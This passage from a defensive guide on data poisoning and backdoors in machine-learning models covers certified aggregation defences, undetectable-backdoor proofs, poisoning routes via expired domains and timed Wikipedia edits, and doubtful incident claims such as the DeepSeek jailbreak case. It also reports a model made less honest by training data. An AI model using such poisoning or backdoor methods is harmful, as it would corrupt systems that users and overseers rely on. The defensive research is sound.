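Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part from the original. A certificate of 15 changes then covers only seven rewritten tickets. If the attacker can change only the labels, the team can assign tickets to parts by their text alone, and the same certificate covers 15 changed labels.

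*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't work on a model trained without poison. If a ticket containing the trigger gets 40 votes to 10, a backdoor planted with 15 or fewer added examples can't have caused its label. But each input has its own vote count, so a certificate for the same ticket without the trigger guarantees nothing about the version with it.

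A certified answer can also be wrong. If the contractors labelled polite outage reports as routine throughout the data, every part contains the mistake and all 50 models may give the same wrong answer.

### The price of splitting the data

A team that splits 2,000 examples into 50 parts has only 40 examples per model, or four per category if there are ten equally common categories. The invented team's 10,000 examples would give each model 200. But if only five of the 10,000 were about legal threats, at least 45 of the 50 models would have no example of that category, so that category would rarely win a vote.

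*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises this as a general objection. Certified defences of this kind assume that every pattern the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can supply, but many important patterns in real datasets are rare. A method that ignores any pattern found in only a few examples will ignore legitimate patterns from rare customers as well as the attacker's.

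Levine and Feizi's results show how the trade-off varies. The median certificate in the table is the attack size at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
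| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

More parts gave larger certificates for the digits. For the traffic signs and photographs, the individual models became so weak that the certificates shrank.

These models learned from scratch, and a fine-tuned language model would probably learn more from 200 examples. Levine and Feizi saw a similar benefit when they assumed the attacker could change only labels, which let all the models learn from the unlabelled photographs before seeing any labels. With 250 parts, the vote was right 90.3% of the time and the median certificate was 124 changed labels.

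Even so, 50 models can certify an answer against at most 25 changes, and several of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier used 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Certifying against 90 changes would take at least 180 models that all agree, each trained on about 55 examples. A contractor who labels 2,000 tickets could still poison every part of the training data.

The proof suggests that the team would do better to assign examples to parts by who supplied them, although these experiments don't test this. All of one labeller's tickets would then go into the same part, so a dishonest labeller would control only one vote, however many tickets they poisoned. This works only if people can't submit work under several names, and it would make the parts unequal in size.

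*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the earlier certificates by using each example in several models. If the unproved conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as few examples as possible. A team would then gain more from a base model that needs fewer examples than from a better way of counting votes.

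### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

A written reply is harder to certify than a category because fifty models will seldom produce the same paragraph, and changing one early word affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. "Stability" means the attacker can't change the output at all, while "validity" means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

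Validity can be much easier to guarantee than an unchanged outcome. Suppose 50 models vote on how to handle a ticket: 20 vote to send a help article, 18 to ask for more details, 12 to pass the ticket to a person, and none to issue a refund. An attacker who controls two votes can change the outcome by switching them from the help article to asking for details. To make a refund win, the attacker needs to switch 14 votes, eight from the help article and six from asking for details, which leaves each of those options with 12.

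Ghitu and Wicker tested this on 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing between software tools. They split the examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained an adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different tool. The adapters' combined vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoning won't change the choice, so it can apply to wrong choices as well as right ones.

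Training and deploying the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics card. Answering a request took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, because the card ran the models one after another. At that speed, 50 models would need about 15 seconds per ticket, and probably longer for the invented team, whose model is eight times as large. Such a delay might be acceptable for sorting tickets overnight but not for live chat.

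The guarantees for longer text cover very little of it. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of preferred and rejected answers into 20 parts. With the best voting method, they could certify roughly the first eight tokens of a reply against one altered example, and roughly one token against nine altered examples.

Splitting the data also helped where no certificate could apply. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough that every part would normally contain some poison. In the setup where the attack worked best, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote.

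None of this protects the team from a backdoor in its base model, because all the adapters would share it and could all vote for the attacker's answer. For category labels, the vote might still help the team decide which tickets a person should read. A narrow margin is a good reason to check a ticket, but even a wide margin rules out only small attacks on the fine-tuning data.

### Differentially private training

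Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished model. The usual method for neural networks limits how far each example can move the parameters, then adds random noise. Because of the noise, the same data can produce different models, so the guarantee applies to the probability of each outcome. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses the same property to limit poisoning, since an example that can barely affect the model can't do much damage.

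Let $P$ be the probability of some outcome after training on clean data, and $P'$ its probability after an attacker has altered $k$ examples. Each altered example multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

$$P' \le e^{k\varepsilon} P$$

if a small extra term called delta is ignored. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures the strength of the privacy, and a smaller value requires more noise. The table shows the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

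| $\varepsilon$ | 1 altered example | 10 altered examples | 50 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | About 22,000 | About $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Suppose clean training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that sends a particular outage report to the routine queue. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and ten altered examples, the upper bound on this probability is 22, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is a useful 0.27%, but the extra noise could make the model much less accurate, especially with only 10,000 examples.

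Delta's effect is not always small. In the formula given by *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), ten altered examples at $\varepsilon = 1$ multiply delta by about 12,800, so a delta of 1 in 100,000 would add 0.13 to the limit.

Private training may work better in practice than a weak bound guarantees, but the test results are mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which it gave some protection against specific poisoning attacks but had unpromising results against backdoors. The paper also cites an argument that the protection may come from training settings other than the noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) continues the research on bounds.

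*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that differential privacy's guarantee covers an overall measure such as accuracy, while Deep Partition Aggregation's covers individual predictions. A support desk might choose differentially private training to keep customers' details out of the model's replies, but it shouldn't rely on that training to stop a backdoor.

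### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by making a small change to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. They prove that the bank may be unable to detect this backdoor, under assumptions that depend on what the bank can examine.

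| What the bank can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions, including digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the proof for models that the bank can only query, the company adds a signature check to the classifier. If one part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor.

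When the bank can read the weights, the company has to hide the backdoor better. It runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with prepared ones. To tell these from random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The lattice problems in the table also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

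The attacker in these proofs trains the whole model, so the results apply to the invented team's base model and not to its contractors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and cite the spectral method as evidence. The signature proof applies only partly to an open-weight model, because someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, although they still couldn't find an input that activates it.

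*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result for readable weights to a class of deeper networks. Its backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling the altered model from an honestly trained one. The backdoor requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix, but language models normally train theirs. The paper also describes an earlier construction that covers some language models but relies on a way of scrambling programs that remains far from practical. It also reports a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction, where someone without the key can find more effective manipulations than the backdoor provides.

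These constructions are worst cases that experts designed to defeat inspection. The backdoors in the experiments came mostly from ordinary fine-tuning, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was built to detect. Scanning is still worthwhile against a careless or unsophisticated attacker, but a clean result can't prove that a stranger's model is safe, so the team has to rely partly on who published it.

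### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that finding poisoned examples is also impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with demonstrations rather than a formal proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained classifier then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat appeared in them. In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

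Suppose one large customer of a support desk writes "per our contract" in every ticket, and staff always mark those tickets urgent. A model trained on them learns to associate the phrase with urgency, so any other customer who uses it gets faster service. An attacker could have planted the same tickets with the same labels. A filter that uses only the tickets and labels must classify them the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

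Every filter needs an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The spectral method assumes that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature that appears in as many examples. They prove that if this is true, and if they can predict the effects of training examples accurately enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to a search problem.

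Solving that problem exactly is too slow, so they used an approximation. After they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger was at least 83% in all eight tests. To calculate the scores, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each test, and no small team could train that many language models.

The team can avoid part of the problem by asking whether it wants a rule, regardless of who put it there. If "per our contract" shouldn't affect priority, the team can correct the labels without deciding whether the pattern was an attack. To find out, it would need provenance, such as a record of who submitted and labelled each ticket.

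### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To get 20 + 30, a user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57, which gives 77, and 30 − 57, which gives 73 after wrapping around. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, the errors almost disappear. Even if someone had tampered with the program's answer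 to 20 + 30, the user would almost never ask for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for some machine-learning tasks. For example, if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolate from them. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. This requires no access to the weights and no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, but the model must be accurate on average. The basic version can also magnify the model's ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

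The researchers call their results preliminary. The proofs cover tasks whose true answers follow simple mathematical rules. The urgency of a support ticket doesn't follow such rules, and nobody has a way to work it out from the answers for a few other random tickets.

A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that this can block small manipulations of the input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, so averaging doesn't help.

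Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a defender with clean data can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so their methods are useful only if they require fewer resources. Replacing the base model, already the cheaper choice for the invented team, also removes any backdoor in the old one without anyone having to find it.

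## Incidents, feasibility studies and surveys of practitioners

Proofs and experiments show what poisoned data can do to a model. Public evidence of how often people poison models outside a laboratory comes from reported incidents, scans of model-sharing sites and surveys of people who build AI systems. A reported incident is good evidence of poisoning only if somebody has shown that altered examples entered the training data and changed the model. Most of the cases people cite fail at least one of these tests.

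### Expired domains and timed edits

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get chosen content into large public datasets, and found two ways to do it.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired web domains, a route that NIST's taxonomy also describes. In many image datasets, each entry is a web address with a caption, so the new owner of a lapsed domain can replace the picture but not the caption. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. Older datasets contain more dead links, so $1,000 was enough to control at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M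 took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets to see whether anybody still downloaded the datasets. They logged the requests without serving any pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, left every caption unchanged, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

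The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before its articles are copied. Many language datasets use copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that copy. The copying follows a regular pattern, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to it could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They edited nothing themselves, and they expect account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these shares. A much smaller share may be enough, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

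### Whether those routes are still open

Dataset distributors have only partly closed the expired-domain route. The standard fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes, and the researchers built an optional hash check into the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. However, three large datasets released after the study first appeared did not include hashes.

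The check also discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes their fingerprints. CC3M, a dataset from 2018, originally had 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the pictures still online, so some users will prefer to skip it.

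For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors could undo vandalism before the copy was released. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. As of 2024, the researchers said they had notified Wikimedia but reported no change to the copying procedure.

They also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. In CC3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was a reseller showing advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because more than 170 million of its pictures had changed. The researchers examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is unusually direct evidence that attacks are rare, but it covers only one kind of attack on two datasets. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence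 (TrojAI) Final Report* also calls poisoning at this scale "increasingly practical", but it adds little independent support because it relies partly on a conference talk by Will Pearce, who worked on the Carlini study.

The invented team's public dataset differs from these huge collections, but the team's base model was probably trained on web pages that strangers could edit.

### Tay, spam filters and malware samples

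In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and users were undoubtedly trying to corrupt it. But users could also get Tay to repeat whatever they typed, which requires no learning, and Microsoft didn't say in its public apology how many of the posts came from repetition and how many from learning. Tay is therefore a doubtful example of poisoning, although users clearly abused it.

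Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google runs the filter and could see the false reports, so the attempts are well established, but their effect on the filter is not. Attackers need only user accounts to use this method, and the invented team's feedback button has the same weakness.

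The usual malware example comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Somebody flooded a malware-sharing service with altered copies of one ransomware program. Some of the copies didn't run, yet antivirus tools still assigned them to the same ransomware family. A classifier trained on those samples could have become less accurate, but the case doesn't show that any product did.

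### The DeepSeek claim

The best-known recent claim of data poisoning, made in *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny, a pseudonym, publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, in a public code repository covering more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when a request mentioned Pliny and this kind of jailbreak, without using web search. Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository and called this a real-world case of data poisoning. He also noted that Dominick Romano, who hosts a weekly online discussion about AI, had predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

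This evidence is weak. Figueroa and Pliny didn't examine DeepSeek's training data, and they describe no comparison test, such as repeating the request with an invented name to see whether Pliny's made any difference. The request also told the model to free itself from its restrictions, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Even if R1 did learn from the repository, it could have learned from openly posted jailbreaks, which are quite different from a hidden backdoor with a secret trigger.

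Later accounts sound more certain than the original. *AI Integrity*, a policy report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), states as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", and cites only the original post. *Training Data Poisoning*, a blog post by the security company Lakera, describes prompts hidden in code comments and a phrase that makes the model follow planted instructions, but Figueroa and Pliny mention hiding text in code only as something an attacker could do. Lakera's next example, in which Qwen 2.5's search tool retrieved malicious text from the web, is an attack on a model in use and did not involve its training data.

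CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes behaviour that looks more like a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code for a programming task, but when the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, its code had severe security flaws and wasn't valid. A backdoor makes a model's output change reliably in response to a few words, but a side effect of ordinary training could look the same, so the behaviour alone can't show whether anybody intended it.

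### Pravda and live web search

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite its websites.

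Those citations may result more from live search than from training. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat the claims in an article published that morning and link to it, even if the underlying model never trained on the site. A researcher could test this by turning off search and asking the same questions. If the false claims disappeared, search would be the likely cause, but if they remained, training would be a better explanation, especially for claims that appear only on the network's sites.

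The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because blocking a website from search doesn't change a model that has learned from it. The network's articles may well be in some models' training data too, but the citations can't show that they are, or that they had any effect.

### Poisoning as protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes online groups that openly aim to fill the web with misleading or corrupted material in the hope that future models will learn from it. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter pictures slightly before posting them, so that AI systems have more trouble learning from them. The article reports no commercial model that got worse as a result, and notes that AI companies filter their data before training. It suggests that the specialised systems of hospitals and banks may be more exposed because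 they use narrower datasets and fewer security checks, but gives no example of an attack on one.

Artists had a similar aim in an earlier protest. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, they posted pictures with the words "NoAI" on the portfolio site ArtStation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses this protest to argue that targeted poisoning of image generators is "no longer just academic conjecture". The protest shows that people will try, but not that their pictures entered a training set or had any effect there. The evidence on Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty code to web crawlers, has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues found that most of its code passed a public data filter, so it could enter a training set, but they didn't trace it into a finished model.

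The clearest case of training data changing a real product was an accident. Ye and colleagues noted that Anthropic found a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic could trace the change to the dataset because it had both the data and the model. Outsiders studying DeepSeek or a chatbot with web search have neither.

| Case | Did altered or harmful data enter training? | Did it change the model? |
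|---|---|---|
| Tay | Possibly, through users' messages | Unclear, since Tay could also repeat messages |
| Gmail's spam filter | Spammers tried, using false reports | Not shown |
| Ransomware samples | They reached a shared service | Not shown |
| DeepSeek-R1 and the jailbreak repository | Inferred from the model's answers | Not shown |
| Pravda network | Possibly | Not shown; live search may explain the citations |
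| Nightshade and other protests | Possibly | Not shown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, by accident | Yes, according to the developer |

### Scans of public model repositories

Security companies regularly report malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts 495. JFrog sells software-security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its report specifies that the models carried code that could steal passwords, run system commands or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

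Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can store instructions that the computer runs when somebody loads the file. Malicious instructions of this kind don't require poisoned training data, and the model in the file may work perfectly. A learned backdoor, however, is in the model's parameters, so it remains even if the owner saves them in a safer format.

Earlier scans also counted files that run malicious code on the user's computer. In February 2024, JFrog found about 100 malicious models. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) notes that security researchers may have uploaded some of them in the hope of collecting rewards for finding weaknesses. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* uses the word "backdoor" for this kind of code. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a three-month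 scan of a copy of Hugging Face run by Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, which found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle formats and 15 used a feature of the Keras software library that lets a model include its own code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) defines a malicious model by the dangerous operations it performs, such as running commands, which excludes a model that has only learned to give bad answers.

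Much larger numbers are usually counts of warnings. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, after scanning 4.47 million model versions. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, but such functions can also have harmless uses. JFrog claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms raised by other scanners on the site. This is a sales claim, but if it is even roughly right, the number of warnings is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

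These scans would miss a model like the one Paxton-Fear altered for Semgrep, because its bad behaviour was in its parameters. They are good evidence that people upload malicious files, but almost no evidence either way about learned backdoors.

### The figure of 400 malicious models

*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, reports that a JFrog study found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Other articles repeat the figure, but it isn't in the press release for JFrog's 2025 report. There, JFrog (2025) says that Hugging Face gained more than a million models in 2024 and that the number of malicious ones rose fivefold, without giving a total. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering the same report, gives a 6.5-fold rise.

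A total of 400 is plausible because it lies between the roughly 100 that JFrog found in early 2024 and the 495 in its 2026 report. The 495 figure is safer to quote because JFrog published it directly. The bigger problem is that Verma and Patel use the number in an article mainly about backdoors that a model learns, while JFrog was counting malicious code. The article's four case studies cover malicious files, prompt injection, tampering with stored models and a hijacked software package, but not poisoned training data.

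### What practitioners report

Recent surveys show what companies do about untrusted models but not how often they encounter poisoned data. For its 2026 report, JFrog commissioned a survey of 1,508 security, development and operations staff in eight countries. It found that 53% of organisations run AI models on their own systems in some form and 97% claim to have certified model governance. JFrog argues that the 495 malicious models cast doubt on the 97% figure, but their presence on a public site doesn't show that any of these companies downloaded them. The answers about provenance give more reason to doubt such claims, since 59% said they could see the full provenance of their software, yet 48% needed a week or more to produce proof for an audit.

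JFrog's 2025 survey of more than 1,400 professionals found that 94% of companies used certified lists to control which models and related files staff could use. Of those companies, 37% maintained the lists by hand. A team of three with one base model could easily do the same, though a manual list seems inadequate for a large company.

Academic surveys address the question more directly but are older or very small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) had only 12 participants, so each person accounts for about eight percentage points of any result. That sample is too small to measure how common an attack is, though it can suggest what a few people think.

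*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found practitioners who had encountered poisoning, as well as evasion, where an attacker alters an input to fool a finished model. In earlier work that it summarises, interviews with 28 organisations found that poisoning was the attack they feared most, another 15 interviews found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems, and a study of 83 participants found low awareness of machine-learning security. People who know little about poisoning may fail to recognise it, or may call any bad data "poisoned", so self-reports could understate or overstate how common it is.

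*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners and compared their systems with the attacks studied in research. It concluded that research on poisoning and backdoors assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, which weakens that objection. The objection still applies to attacks that need to flip a large share of the labels.

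### Why there are so few confirmed cases

Confirmed cases could be scarce because few people carry out these attacks, or because victims don't notice them. A lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if victims are likely to notice and disclose them. If one victim in five did so, the chance of hearing about none of 14 attacks would be only 4%. If only one in a hundred did so, the chance of hearing about none of 300 attacks would still be 5%.

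The first assumption is more reasonable for attacks that make a model worse for everyone. Google noticed the flood of false reports to Gmail, and other companies would probably notice a sudden fall in accuracy, even if some never published it. The lack of reports is therefore moderate evidence that such attacks are uncommon. The second assumption is closer to the truth for backdoors. A backdoored model passes its usual tests, the poisoned examples look like honest errors, and the scans of public repositories check for something else, so a lack of reports is to be expected whether backdoors are rare or fairly common.

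A better argument for thinking poisoning attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options. A malicious model file can give them control of a computer as soon as somebody loads it, and a prompt injection works on the day they send it. An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the next round of training and can't be sure the examples will survive filtering. The hundreds of malicious files on Hugging Face fit this argument, although scanners that look only for malicious code would not detect poisoning.

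None of the incidents described here involves someone poisoning a small team's training data. The alleged victims are companies such as Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, which outsiders watch closely and which have staff to investigate. If a contractor poisoned the invented team's tickets, its three members might blame the model and retrain it, and would have little reason to write about it. The absence of small teams from the record is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. Their low value as targets is a stronger reason to expect few attacks, unless the model controls something worth stealing, such as refunds.

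## Defences a small project can afford

The invented team is an unlikely target, so it would struggle to justify weeks of security work. The ten measures below, listed in order of value for effort, would take about 41 hours, or less than two working days for each of the team's three members. The order and the hours are estimates for this team. Retraining would add about $50, assuming each run takes two hours on a rented graphics card at $2.50 an hour.

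| Measure | Estimated effort | Threat it addresses | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and human approval | 4 hours | Costly actions by a misbehaving model | Wrong answers and misrouted tickets |
| Safe file formats, fixed versions, checksums | 2 hours | Malicious code in downloads, files that change later | Backdoors the publisher's model has already learned |
| Logs and a saved earlier version | 3 hours | Slow recovery | Harm before anyone notices |
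| Provenance table | 4 hours | Bad examples that nobody can trace | Suppliers who use false names |
| Limits per contributor | 3 hours | One account that floods the data | Several accounts, or attacks that need few examples |
| Hand-checked test set | 6 hours | Consistent labelling errors | Triggers that the test set doesn't contain |
| Label audit and review of flagged examples | 8 hours, $25 | Honest errors and crude label flipping | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
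| Reviewed changes to the dataset | 2 hours, then 20 minutes per change | Unnoticed bulk edits | Bad examples that look reasonable |
| Comparison of versions and varied test inputs | 6 hours | Visible changes in behaviour | Triggers that nobody thought to try |
| Retraining with one source left out | 3 hours, $25 | A known behaviour of unknown origin | Behaviour that nobody has seen |

Limits on the deployed model come first because they work even if every other check has failed. The latest list of ten security risks from OWASP (2026), a community that publishes free security guidance, gives some support for this priority. OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists excessive agency, where a model has more access or authority than it needs, as third, supply-chain risks as fourth, and data and model poisoning as fifth. In OWASP's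 announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the experts' ranking and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency, although his company sells protection against it.

### A provenance table

The team needs one row for each training example, which its helpdesk and labelling software can probably export.

| Example | Source | Text from | Label from | Added |
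|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4127 | Own tickets | Customer 218 | Staff member B | 3 March |
| 8360 | Contractors | Customer 77 | Labeller 4 | 10 March |
| 9511 | User feedback | Account 1093 | Account 1093 | 12 March |

The third row deserves the most attention because one account controls both the text and the label, and so can pair a trigger with a wrong answer. If the team accepts only a ticket number and a category from contractors, they can't add words to the ticket. A dishonest labeller could still use something already in the tickets, such as a product name, as a trigger.

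For machine-written examples, the team should also record the model that wrote them and its base model, since unwanted traits pass most reliably between related models. The team should keep its source records separate from the training text so that a source tag can't become an accidental trigger.

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a more elaborate version. It proposes a cryptographically signed database that keeps every past entry, so that no single person can alter the record unnoticed. For three people who trust each other, a spreadsheet under version control, which saves every past version and records who changed it, gives most of the benefit.

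### Fixed versions and checksums

A publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can replace a model or dataset without changing the name on its download page. The team should therefore download one exact version, keep a copy and record its checksum (a hash of the whole file). The training script can recalculate the checksum before every run and stop if it differs. The NSA sheet has a similar rule for its signed database, which is to abort the training and audit the data if the check fails.

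A checksum recorded after the download can only reveal later changes. To find out whether someone swapped the file earlier, the team has to compare it with a checksum from the publisher, preferably one published on a different site. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out that these checks compare a file with its source and don't cover changes made before publication. A model poisoned before publication will therefore still match the publisher's checksum.

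*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes adding digital signatures and a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the fingerprints of many items into one. A Merkle tree is useful when a dataset is too large to compare line by line, but the team has a single file of 10,000 rows, and version control already shows which rows changed. Signatures would show who recorded each label, but if a contractor signed 90 poisoned labels, the signatures would still be valid.

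### File formats that can't run code

A pickle file can run code as it loads, so a malicious one may give an attacker control of the computer before the team even uses the model. Safer formats such as safetensors contain only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no code to run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends these formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the team should choose another model or convert the file on a temporary machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

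A safe weights file can still come with unsafe scripts. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes a case from May 2026 in which a Hugging Face repository topped the site's trending list while its loading script ran an information-stealing program. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a download is safe. The team should not run code from a model's repository, and should use only models that its existing software can load without that code.

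None of this affects a learned backdoor. The easiest protection against one is to download the model from its original publisher. If the team has to use a stranger's altered copy, running a model scanner on it is worth the extra work, even though a clean result proves little.

### Reviewed changes and limits per contributor

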